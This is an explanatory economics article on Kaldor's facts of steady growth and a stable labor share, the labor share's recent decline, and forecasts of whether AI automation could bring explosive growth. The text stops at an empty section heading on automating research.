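# Kaldor's facts of steady growth and a stable labor share, and whether AI would break them

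## Kaldor's facts and how well they have held

Kaldor's facts are regularities in the growth of capitalist economies that the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor published in 1961. The two that matter most here are that output per worker grows at a steady percentage rate over the long run, and that workers and the owners of capital receive roughly constant shares of income. Economists have spent decades building growth models that reproduce this pattern. The facts come up in debates about artificial intelligence because machines able to do most human work could end both regularities, speeding up growth and shrinking the share of income that people earn by working.

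### The list

Kaldor gave the list in a conference chapter, *Capital Accumulation and Economic Growth*. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, reprint the passage, which in paraphrase runs:

1. Total output and output per worker grow at a steady rate, and productivity growth shows no tendency to fall.
2. Capital per worker keeps rising.
3. The rate of profit on capital is steady, at least in developed countries.
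4. The ratio of capital to output has no long-term trend, allowing for how fully firms use their plant.
5. The share of profits in income moves with the share of investment in output. Where the investment share is constant, the shares of profits and wages are constant too.
6. Growth rates differ between countries, with a spread of 2 to 5% a year among the fast growers, and the differences go together with differences in investment and profit shares.

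Four years earlier, in *A Model of Economic Growth* (1957), Kaldor had already noted that income shares, the capital-output ratio and the profit rate were constant in Britain and the United States, and had argued that a satisfactory model must explain this. The 1961 chapter added the word "stylized". Kaldor argued that because statistics always come with snags and qualifications, a theorist should leave out the detail and start from the broad tendencies, without vouching for their historical accuracy. The chapter contains no data of its own. As Herrendorf and colleagues note, Kaldor was distilling other people's scattered evidence, which described the world before 1950.

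Later versions of the list usually drop the condition in the fifth fact, that shares are steady in periods when investment is a steady share of output. The condition mattered to Kaldor because his theory of distribution made the profit share depend on investment. In the simplest version of that theory, workers spend all their wages, so the saving that pays for investment has to come out of profits, and the profit share equals the investment share divided by the fraction of profits that capitalists save. If investment is 20% of output and capitalists save 60% of profits, profits are a third of income. If investment rises to 24%, profits rise to 40%. Under Kaldor's theory, a long investment boom, in data centers for example, would be a reason to expect the profit and labor shares to change.

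### How the facts fit together

The labor share is the fraction of income paid for work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the best-known series, defines it as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation, including benefits as well as wages. The rest is the capital share, which consists of profits, interest, rent, and the money firms set aside to replace worn-out equipment.

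Three of the facts are linked because the capital share equals the return on capital multiplied by the ratio of capital to output. If capital is worth three years' output and earns 11% a year before depreciation, its owners receive 0.11 × 3 = 33% of income, and workers receive the other 67%. Any two of the three quantities determine the third, so a steady return and a steady capital-output ratio imply steady shares. Herrendorf and colleagues report postwar US averages close to these numbers: a gross return of 11.1%, capital worth 2.89 years' output, and a labor share of 68% in the corporate sector.

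The arithmetic does not explain why the shares stay constant while capital per worker grows. Capital per worker in the United States grew by 1.4% a year between 1947 and 2017, a rate that doubles it about every fifty years. The effect of a doubling on the shares depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily capital can replace labor in production. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labor when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital.

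If an economy with a labor share of two thirds doubles its capital per worker without new technology, the effect on the labor share depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. If the elasticity is 0.5, firms have little use for the extra machines, and the return on capital falls to a quarter of its old level relative to the wage. Even with twice the capital, capital income halves relative to wage income, and the labor share rises to 80%. If the elasticity is 1.25, machines replace workers more easily, and the relative return on capital falls only to about 57% of its old level. Capital income then grows relative to wage income, and the labor share falls to about 63.5%. At an elasticity of exactly one, the fall in the relative return offsets the increase in capital, and the labor share stays at two thirds. Economists call capital and labor gross complements when the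 elasticity is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one.

So a century of capital accumulation should have pushed the labor share a long way up or down, unless the elasticity happens to be one. John Maynard Keynes called the share's stability "a bit of a miracle", as Neiman, an economist who later helped document the labor share's decline, recalls in an essay on that work.

### Uzawa's theorem

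The usual explanation of the miracle is that technology offsets the accumulation of capital. In 1961, the year of Kaldor's chapter, the Japanese economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved how special that technology has to be. Suppose that production has constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the capital and twice the labor make twice the output. Suppose too that the economy is on a balanced growth path, where output and capital grow at the same constant rate. Then one can write production along that path as

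Y = F(K, AL),

where Y is output, K capital, L the number of workers and A the level of technology. Technology appears only as a multiplier on labor. Progress of this kind is labor-augmenting: it acts as if there were more workers.

A numerical example illustrates the proof. Suppose that over some decades output and capital both triple while the workforce doubles. With the old technology, tripling output would have taken three times the capital and three times the labor. Capital has tripled, since it is made from output and the two have grown together. But labor is short by a factor of 1.5, so technology must have made each worker equivalent to 1.5 workers, with no similar change needed for capital.

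This also explains the stable shares. If A grows at the right pace, capital per *effective* worker stays constant, and so do the shares, whatever the elasticity of substitution. Progress that also made machines more effective would upset this balance, and the shares would drift. The exception is the Cobb-Douglas production function, the standard textbook form, in which the elasticity is exactly one. There, improvements in machines and in workers both reduce to a single multiplier on total output, so no one can tell them apart, and the shares stay constant under either.

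The theorem turned Kaldor's list into a test for growth models. A model with a balanced growth path reproduces the first five facts, but such a path requires either labor-augmenting progress or Cobb-Douglas production. Robert Solow's 1956 model passes if its technology takes the right form, which is a large part of why it became the standard one. Herrendorf and colleagues write that economists still see consistency with the facts as the "minimum requirement for a credible model of economic growth". Economists mostly adopted the assumption of labor-augmenting progress because it reproduces the facts, without separate evidence that technology works that way. When a standard model predicts steady growth, the prediction therefore follows from an assumption its builders made, which matters when forecasters rely on the model.

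### The record since 1961

Half a century later, Jones and Romer (2010), in *The New Kaldor Facts*, treated the original list as a success. They wrote that its first five facts had moved from research papers into textbooks, and that the features a model needs to explain them were no longer in dispute. For the next round of theory, they proposed a new list that focuses on ideas, institutions, population and human capital, and gives physical capital a peripheral role. One of the new facts is that growth has accelerated. Over thousands of years, the growth rates of population and income per person rose from almost zero to those of the last century. Kaldor's first fact, steady growth, therefore describes only the modern period.

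Jones and Romer did not re-measure the old facts. Herrendorf and colleagues did, for the United States and Britain after the Second World War. They left out countries such as Germany, France and Japan, where fast catch-up growth after the war would have obscured any long-run trend. These are their annual growth rates per worker, in percent:

| | 1947–67 | 1967–87 | 1987–2007 | 2007–17 | Whole period |
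|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US output | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| UK output | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| US capital | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

They find that constant trends are a reasonable first description of most of the data, with sizeable swings around them. But the departures are substantial. US output per worker grew half as fast in the two decades after 1967 as in the two before, and more slowly still in the last decade of the table, which contains the Great Recession. Kaldor's claim that productivity growth shows no tendency to fall has not held up. The capital-output ratio rose in Britain, chiefly because houses became much more expensive. The US labor share had no trend until 1990 and then declined, while the British share fell in the 1970s and 1980s and then recovered to about two thirds.

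Herrendorf and colleagues trace the slowdown in part to a shift of spending from goods to services, where productivity improves more slowly. In their model, growth is constant if output is measured in units of investment goods, but it slows if output is measured as national statisticians do, with an index that keeps updating its prices. Some of the disagreement over whether growth has been "steady" is therefore about how to measure output, although the official index tracks people's welfare better and is the one in which growth has slowed.

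### Why the labor share fell

The labor share also fell outside America. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) that the worldwide corporate labor share fell from about 64% in 1975 to about 59% in 2012, and that it trended down in 42 of the 59 countries with long enough records. Economists have offered at least four explanations other than automation in the strict sense, which the models of full automation treat separately.

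Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed roughly half of the decline to cheaper capital goods. The price of investment goods relative to consumer goods fell by about a quarter over the period, largely because of computers, and the labor share fell more in countries where that price fell more. From this comparison they estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of about 1.25. But many estimates from data on firms and industries are well below one, and at such values cheaper capital goods would have raised the labor share. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, in *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), put the elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7 for US manufacturing.

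David Autor and four co-authors looked at differences between firms in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). Very productive firms tend to pay out a small share of their revenue in wages, so when sales shift toward them, the national labor share falls even if no single firm changes its behavior. US census data fit this explanation. Between 1982 and 2012, the four largest firms' share of sales in the average manufacturing industry rose from about 38% to 43%, and in retail it roughly doubled from 15%. The labor share fell most in the industries that became more concentrated, mostly because sales shifted between firms, while the labor share at the typical firm changed little. The evidence shows where the decline happened more clearly than why the large firms gained market share, which could itself be due to technology.

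In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin called offshoring a leading, but unproven, explanation for the decline. American industries with the largest growth in import competition also had the largest falls in payroll's share of income. Extrapolated to the whole economy, this relationship could account for 3.3 points of a 3.9-point decline over a quarter of a century. But offshoring doesn't easily explain declines in other countries. Neiman points out that the labor share also fell in China and India, where much of the offshored work went.

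The remaining explanations concern measurement. In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015), Matthew Rognlie subtracted depreciation, which no one can spend as income and which has grown as firms switched to equipment and software that wear out or become outdated quickly. Net of depreciation, the capital share in the large rich economies has risen since 1948, but all of the long-run rise came from housing. The combined contribution of all other sectors was zero or slightly negative over the whole period, because a fall up to the 1970s offset the later rise.

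In *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020), Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng made the stronger claim that the entire US decline came from an accounting change, in which statisticians began to treat software, research and artistic works as investment. If a firm sells goods worth 100, pays its production workers 60 and its researchers 10, and keeps 30, its labor share is 70%. If statisticians then count the research as an asset worth 10 that the firm has made for itself, output rises to 110 and capital income to 40. Pay is still 70, so the labor share falls to 64% even though the firm's sales and payments haven't changed. The new accounts may still be the better guide to who gains, since the firm owns these assets and collects the income from them.

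The measured labor share also needs correcting for business owners who take their pay as profit for tax reasons. Platypus Economics, an economics newsletter, reports that Matt Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the measured US decline to this relabeling and to related changes in the legal form of businesses. Most of the missing labor income is in professional services, finance and health care. Owners and workers in these fields are often the same people, as econjared explains in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*

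The studies attribute half, five sixths, all and a third of the fall in the labor share to different causes, which adds up to far more than the whole. They cover different countries and periods and use different definitions, so they contradict each other less than the fractions suggest, but they cannot all be entirely right. The measurement papers cast the most doubt on a large fall before about 2000. They are less relevant to what has happened since the pandemic.

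### The figures for 2026

In the second quarter of 2026 the US labor share was 52.8%, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. That is 11 points below its level in the first quarter of 2000, which was 63.9% according to Crosby (2026), *A new low for American workers*. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr discussed the series in a speech on AI and inequality on 12 November. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Barr said that the share stayed between 60 and 65% after the war, began to fall in 2001, fell faster after the pandemic, and had fallen particularly steeply over the past year. He accepted that changes in how income is classified explain part of the fall, but said that a downward trend remains after adjusting for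 them.

The gap between the series and the textbook two thirds overstates how far the labor share has fallen. The series covers only the nonfarm business sector, though news reports often call it a share of GDP or of national income. It divides pay by the market value of what that sector adds, including depreciation and sales taxes, and textbook calculations often leave those taxes out. Since the series ran at 60 to 65% even when economists thought of the labor share as two thirds, between 2 and 7 points of today's 14-point gap come from differences in definition. A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, is lower still. It was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which put 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 below one half. That measure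 counts none of what the self-employed earn as pay.

Most of the fall came before AI was in wide use. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the business-sector labor share had already fallen about eight of the 11 points, to around 56%. Almost one of the remaining roughly three points came in a single quarter. Fortune (2026) reported a share of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025. The share was still 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, then fell to 52.8% in the second.

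That last drop does not look much like automation. The labor share equals labor cost per unit of output divided by the price of output. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (2026) first estimates for the quarter, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7% and productivity at only 1.4%, so labor cost per unit rose by 1.3%. The share could fall only because the prices businesses charged rose faster. Adjusted for consumer-price inflation, hourly pay fell at a 3.1% rate, which implies that consumer prices were rising by about 6% a year. Workers lost ground to prices and profit margins while productivity grew at an ordinary pace.

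In the third quarter, by contrast, productivity grew at a rate of 3.6% and unit labor costs fell by 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), so the labor share must have fallen again unless output prices fell too. Fast productivity growth with falling unit labor costs is closer to what one would expect if machines were taking over work. But quarterly productivity figures are volatile, and Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Barr saw "relatively little displacement" of workers up to November.

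## Should forecasters expect steady growth to continue?

The first of Kaldor's facts, steady growth of output per worker, can also be used as a forecast. Income per person in the richest economies grew about 2% a year through electrification, antibiotics and computers, so it might well grow at the same rate through AI. This is an outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases without a model of the current one. The forecast depends heavily on how far back the record goes.

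### Two records, two forecasts

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson compared a short record of economic growth with a long one. He examined whether gross world product (GWP), the world economy's total annual output, could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. He calls this explosive growth. It would be about ten times the recent rate and would double the world economy every two to three years.

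The short record covers income per person in the countries with the most advanced technology. Economists usually use the United States to represent them, and its income per person has grown by an average of about 2% a year since 1870. If that trend continues to 2100, the world economy would grow slightly faster than 2% a year, with the extra growth coming from rising population and poorer countries catching up.

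Growth in gross world product (GWP) has sped up since 10,000 BCE. It first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold increases took more than six thousand years, and the second took about five hundred. If the next one comes faster still, growth will reach 30% a year within decades. Growth whose percentage rate keeps rising is called super-exponential.

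Even the modest forecast implies large changes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites the historian Ian Morris, who points out that another century of growth at 3.5% would make the world economy about 30 times bigger. Morris doubts that the planet has the resources for it.

### Roodman's model

Davidson's colleague David Roodman made the best-known forecast from the long record in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His series for gross world product starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people living on $400 a year each) and ends at about $74 trillion in 2019.

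Roodman's model is closely related to Solow's. In both, an economy combines labor, capital, skills and technology to make output, and people invest part of that output in more capital and skills. Growth settles down in Solow's model because the workforce and technology grow at fixed rates set from outside the model. In Roodman's model, output increases these too, since more food supports more people and a richer society spends more on finding new ideas. All four are then accumulable inputs, meaning they increase when output does.

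Ideas make the feedback unusually strong, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit of each input and makes one unit of output. Over a generation, investment adds one unit to every input. Twice the workers, machines and skills make twice the output, and twice the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input grows from 2 to 6 and output grows ninefold, to 36. In the generation after that, output grows 49-fold.

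An economy like this doubles faster and faster, and in the smooth mathematical version its output reaches infinity on a definite date. If one doubling takes 1,000 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. For Roodman's fitted curve, the median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. Davidson used the model for a more sensible question, when GWP will first grow by more than 30% in a year. The median answer is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. These ranges allow for random shocks and imprecise estimates, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

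Extrapolating from this kind of curve has failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve like Roodman's to world population and, apparently as a joke, announced that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Roodman reads his own result as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a forecast of infinite output. When he added natural resources that growth can use up, the simulated explosive growth turned into a collapse.

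The model also fits the modern period badly. Roodman tested it by fitting it only to the data before a given date and predicting the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 came in near the top of the predicted range or above it, while the four figures since 1990 came in low. Davidson finds that income per person at the frontier has also grown more slowly since 1900 than such models predict. By 2021, these models implied that gross world product should already be growing at about 7% a year, twice the actual rate. Davidson built a version that starts from actual growth, and it predicts explosive growth about 40 years later.

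The ancient figures are weak too. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so the early GWP series is mostly population guesses multiplied by a constant. Davidson thinks the growth rate could have been flat from 5000 BCE to 1600, in which case it rose slowly once, around the industrial revolution, and there was no long acceleration. Some separate evidence supports the feedback between people and ideas. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that lost contact with each other about 10,000 years ago, and found that their ranking by initial population exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500. But that is five data points, and Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate.

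In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) again gets a median date of 2047. He calls the 12,000-year record the outside view and the expectation of 2.5% growth or less the inside view, because that expectation relies on specifics such as slowing population growth. So both camps can claim to be following the record. To choose between the records, a forecaster needs some idea of why growth sped up and then stopped speeding up.

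### The case for steady growth

The recent data are far better than the ancient data, and they come from an economy more like the one people want to forecast. Davidson himself gives them more weight for the near future. They also cover several technologies that people might have expected to speed up growth, as Charles Jones, co-author of *The New Kaldor Facts*, notes in an essay summarized in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet each changed daily life, but none visibly changed the 2% trend. Sustaining that trend may have required all of them.

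Experts mostly expect the trend to continue. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, economists' average forecast for growth of world income per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Every respondent saw at least a 90% chance that growth would average less than 5%. But they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, and the survey provided data only from 1900 on and included no questions about AI or extreme outcomes. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, found that published projections generally expect growth of world income per person to keep slowing. Agreement among such projections is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of those Davidson examined assume that technology improves at a constant rate.

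The Baumol effect is a better argument for steady growth. When some activities improve quickly and others slowly, the fast-improving ones become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so the growth of the whole economy increasingly depends on the slow ones.

The economist Dietrich Vollrath, who reviewed Davidson's report, gives an example with two products. Productivity in making A grows by 100% a year, and productivity in making B doesn't grow at all. Suppose people always want the two in equal amounts, and half the workforce makes each. After a year, a third of the workers can make all the A that people want, the rest make B, and total output is up 33%. Output growth then falls to 20% in the second year and 3% by the fifth. By the tenth year, A's productivity has risen a thousandfold, but almost everyone makes B, growth is below 0.1%, and output has not quite doubled.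 If B's productivity grew by 10% a year instead, growth would settle near 10%. Long-run growth therefore depends on the product whose productivity grows slowest, among those people won't do without.

Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, argues that technology has already advanced rapidly in two parts of the economy without causing explosive growth overall. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with one machine, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of US output to a couple of percent. The amount of computing a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year for decades, while US productivity growth has if anything slowed. Jones doubts that more machines would help much with many of the things people still spend money on. A self-driving car replaces the driver, but a million more of them won't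 get anyone across town faster. Faster travel requires inventions, which depend on experiments that take time.

Vollrath adds that people may not want all the output they could have. If wages grew by 10% a year, someone who started work at 21 could have four times the living standard by 35, and might well retire. Even if AI could replace people in every task, he put the chance of explosive growth near zero for *output* and at perhaps 20% for *productivity*. He conceded to Davidson that some wants are harder to satisfy, since people who stop buying refrigerators may keep paying for better health indefinitely.

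How much growth an economy can get before the slow activities hold it back depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks and not between capital and labor. Suppose that AI makes half of all tasks, by cost, free and unlimited, and that workers stay in their old jobs. Output then rises by a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity. Benjamin Jones told Davidson that the gain would be only 50%. Davidson replied that a standard value of two thirds gives a fourfold increase. Charles Jones's 2026 essay has a similar calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, about half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%. All three answers fit the formula, at different elasticities:

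| Elasticity between tasks | Output after half of tasks become free | Years of 30% growth this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.19 times | 0.7 |
| 0.37 | 1.5 times | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 5.3 |

Automating half of all work could not produce a full year of explosive growth at the low end, but could produce about five years at the high end if it happened fast enough.

Forecasters still disagree about how much AI will raise growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to US data and conclude that these "weak links" limit explosive growth. In an early version of the paper, output is only 4% higher by 2040, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). Growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by then, according to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) by Bayesian Investor, who expects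 automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30%. Charles Jones still calls an acceleration "distinctly possible", despite 150 years of steady growth, in the abstract of *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026).

### Why growth stopped accelerating

Davidson accepts that partial automation leaves bottlenecks, but he answers the steady-growth forecast by explaining why growth leveled off. Until about 1880, more output meant more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then families in rich countries began having fewer children as they grew richer. More output no longer meant more workers, and growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as this explanation would predict. If AI systems could do everything workers do, people could again turn output into labor, this time by building more machines. On this account, the last 140 years are a good guide to the future only as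 long as AI systems can't do everything workers do.

He also argues that steady growth is an odd thing to expect. In an economy with a fixed number of researchers, growth is steady only if each 1% improvement in technology takes exactly as much work as the last. If each takes a little more work, growth fades away, and if each takes a little less, growth accelerates without limit. Steady growth therefore depends on a finely tuned assumption that economists have struggled to justify.

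Davidson is about 75% confident that growth has been steady because the number of researchers has grown exponentially along with population, roughly offsetting the fact that ideas have been getting harder to find. But the United Nations expects population growth to slow sharply this century, and income growth should slow with it. So without advanced AI, Davidson expects growth below the 2% trend.

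Anton Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, is unconvinced by the fine-tuning argument. He argues that any theory that predicts something imposes exact conditions on the world, as Newton's physics does, and that we should judge those conditions by whether they are plausible and fit the evidence. Vollrath similarly objects that economists can observe the number of researchers, so it isn't a hidden parameter that has to be just right. They have a point, since a regularity can be real even if no one can derive it. But this helps the steady-growth forecast less than it might seem to, because if steady growth depended on a growing supply of researchers, either a shrinking population or AI researchers would change it.

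Korinek worries about structural breaks, times when the relationships behind growth change. For example, someone who extrapolated the size of the largest animals from single cells to dinosaurs would by now expect animals tall enough to reach the moon. He would put some weight on steady growth, some on acceleration and a significant amount on neither pattern holding. He also thinks the Industrial Revolution was a structural break, which would make Roodman's single curve across it misleading.

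Davidson gives explosive growth this century a probability of more than 10%. He multiplies a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that it then leads to explosive growth. These are lower bounds, and an appendix puts his actual estimate at about 30%. In a post introducing the report, he also gave at least a 25% chance to a marked slowdown in which the world economy takes about 50 years to double (growth of about 1.4% a year). Much of the doubt about explosive growth was, as of 2021, about when AI would arrive. For anyone who is sure that machines will be able to do all human work this century, Davidson's reasoning implies a probability of more than a third.

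### Can growth rise tenfold again?

Benjamin Jones disputes inferring a future acceleration from past ones. Davidson's tenfold ratio depends on the starting growth rate. If growth was once 0.3%, it has since risen tenfold, but if it was once 0.03%, the increase is a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the increase is infinite, which no one would take to mean that infinite growth is possible. According to Jones, the record firmly supports the claim that growth can rise by about three percentage points, but it contains nothing like a rise of nearly thirty.

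Davidson replies by imagining two economists in 1600, when the world economy was growing at about 0.3% a year. One argues that growth has already risen tenfold from 0.03%, so 3% is conceivable. The other, who would have been wrong, answers that growth has risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% is absurd because the economy would double every 25 years. Davidson grants that the tenfold ratio is fragile, and suggests using only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of the economy. His example is a good reason not to dismiss 30% growth out of hand, but it is weak evidence that such growth will happen, since it shows the tenfold rule working only once and the earlier tenfold rise comes from the least reliable data.

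Jones also argues that after 25 years of 30% annual growth, people would be roughly a thousand times richer and would have had to replace most of their equipment and infrastructure, despite resistance from everyone who owned the old kind. Davidson answers that much growth could come without new infrastructure. Average world income is about $10,000 a year, and some people already consume $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would be a hundredfold increase, which would take about 18 years at 30% growth. Jones replies that this is a different argument, about poor countries catching up. Many of them are poor because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, he says, which AI would not obviously fix. By the end of the exchange, he found a limited burst of explosive growth, lasting perhaps a decade, more plausible than a sustained one.

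Korinek adds that GWP might not show the change at all. He imagines humans on one island selling oil to AIs on another and buying services from them. The AI economy doubles almost every year. But its services make up a small part of what the humans buy, and the AIs' demand for energy raises the price the humans pay for it, so human GDP rises only modestly. Official statistics count what humans consume and invest, but treat most of what an AI system uses as an intermediate cost. Korinek called this one of his central scenarios. If he is right, a forecast of 2% growth could prove correct during the largest economic change in history.

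### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then both at the research group Epoch AI, tried to quantify these arguments in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They describe three ways that AI capable of replacing workers might cause explosive growth.

One is the feedback between output and ideas that Davidson describes. They calculate, using a standard estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, that growth accelerates if doubling all the inputs that can be accumulated, with technology unchanged, raises output by more than about 60%.

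Another argument for faster growth relies on cheap digital workers rather than new ideas. They estimate that, at 2023 hardware prices, the computing power to match one worker would cost about $15,000 if software were as efficient as the human brain. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could then expand its workforce fast enough to grow by 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, which is within the range of expert estimates, the economy could not grow that fast at 2023 prices, though they expected prices to halve about every two and a half years.

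The remaining mechanism is a one-time burst of growth. Output rises a hundredfold if AI takes over 90% of tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and the displaced workers all move to the last 10%. Without that move, output would rise tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu consider elasticities below about a third implausible, because studies of capital and labor find values between 0.45 and 0.87. Charles Jones's 19% figure requires an elasticity of 0.2. But tasks may be harder to substitute for one another than capital and labor are, so those studies can't establish the elasticity between tasks.

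Of the nine counterarguments they examine, these three look strongest:

- **Regulation.** Governments could restrict large training runs or require humans in courtrooms and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such limits would last worldwide for decades. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and smugglers defeated the ban.
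- **Inputs that investment can't increase.** Land and energy are the obvious candidates. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and cities cover under 2% of habitable land, which leaves room for something like a hundredfold expansion. A crude count of past bottlenecks gives a 40% chance that a new one appears before growth rises tenfold, but they think the details point to a lower figure.
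- **Slow automation.** A 10,000-fold increase in output spread evenly over 80 years is only about 12% growth a year. They expect 30 to 40 years at the slowest, and note that if tasks are hard to substitute, most of the gain comes at the end, when the last bottlenecks go.

Erdil and Besiroglu rate each of the three obstacles as unlikely to prevent explosive growth. The chance that at least one of them does could still be high, but they warn against multiplying the probabilities, because some of the obstacles depend on the same unknown elasticity. They therefore relied on judgment rather than calculation when they gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Because those odds also cover whether the automation happens at all, they must think explosive growth more likely than not once it does. The Foundation for American Innovation critique calls both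 their review and Davidson's report useful thought experiments with limited methods.

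## How full automation would end both regularities

Davidson argues that growth has been steady because economies can't manufacture workers. If he is right, machines that do all human work should end that steadiness. Trammell and Korinek (2020) surveyed the many models growth theorists have used to test this idea in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and found a wide range of possible outcomes. AI might lower the growth rate, raise it permanently, or make it accelerate until land or energy ran short. Wages might fall, lag behind output, keep up with it or outpace it.

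In a shorter version of the survey, revised in September 2025, Trammell and Korinek (2023) call it a robust result that fully automating production would greatly raise growth and lower the labor share, ending both of Kaldor's facts. They mean that this follows under almost any standard assumptions, and they don't estimate how likely full automation is. The range of outcomes remains wide for wages and for economies that automate only research.

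### Machines that need no workers

Today, sustained growth requires technology that makes workers more effective, as in Uzawa's theorem. The simplest model of full automation removes this requirement:

Y = AK + BL.

Here each of the K machines makes A units of output a year and each of the L workers makes B units, with or without the other. If a machine makes output worth its own cost each year, and its owner spends a fifth of that on new machines, the number of machines grows by 20% a year without any new inventions.

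Suppose also that the labor share starts at two thirds, the number of workers is constant, and each worker's output rises by 2% a year. The economy then develops as follows:

| Year | Output | Growth rate | Labor share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 8% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 15% | 28% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 19% | 7% | 1.49 |
| 30 | 80.3 | 20% | 1.5% | 1.81 |

Workers are paid what they produce, so their wages keep rising by 2% a year. After 20 years they are about 50% richer, but the economy has grown 14-fold, so they receive only 7% of its income. If the machines also improve, growth speeds up further. People might save less as they get richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about saving, this would not stop the acceleration.

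Wages are harder to predict than the labor share. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise quickly, because even a tiny share of an enormous economy can be a lot of money. But investors might stop buying tools for workers and buy robots instead, which could keep wages from rising. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, and wages rise only if workers' technology improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

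Full automation could happen even if robots never get cheaper. If a machine can do any job but costs far more than a worker, no one will buy it at first. But ordinary growth keeps raising wages, so at some point the machine becomes worth buying. On this reasoning, steady growth would eventually lead to the automation that ends it, though possibly not for a very long time.

### Land and other limits

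Machines can't make more land. Trammell and Korinek prefer a version of the model in which land and other natural resources receive a fixed 5% of income. Capital grows along with output, so long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the income share of the inputs that can't be accumulated. If that share is two thirds, as when labor is the only such input, progress of 1.33% a year produces 2% growth. If machines replace labor and only the 5% share for natural resources remains, the same progress produces growth of about 27%.

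Growth in this version is more than ten times faster, but it is steady again. The labor share still falls to zero, and wages do worse than in the model without land. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, wages stagnate when technology improves both equally and fall when it improves only the machines. Under the stricter assumption that output can't grow much without more natural resources, growth would eventually stop. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon, since the resource share is below 5% and not noticeably rising.

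In one special case, growth speeds up while the labor share stays constant. Suppose robots can build more robots without human help, but making consumer goods takes both capital and labor, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. If capital earns a third of the income from consumer goods and grows by 20% a year, consumption grows by almost 7% a year and workers keep two thirds of that income. At a higher elasticity the labor share would fall, and at a lower one the shortage of workers would hold consumption back. Trammell and Korinek set the case aside because it depends so heavily on that exact elasticity.

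### Automating research alone

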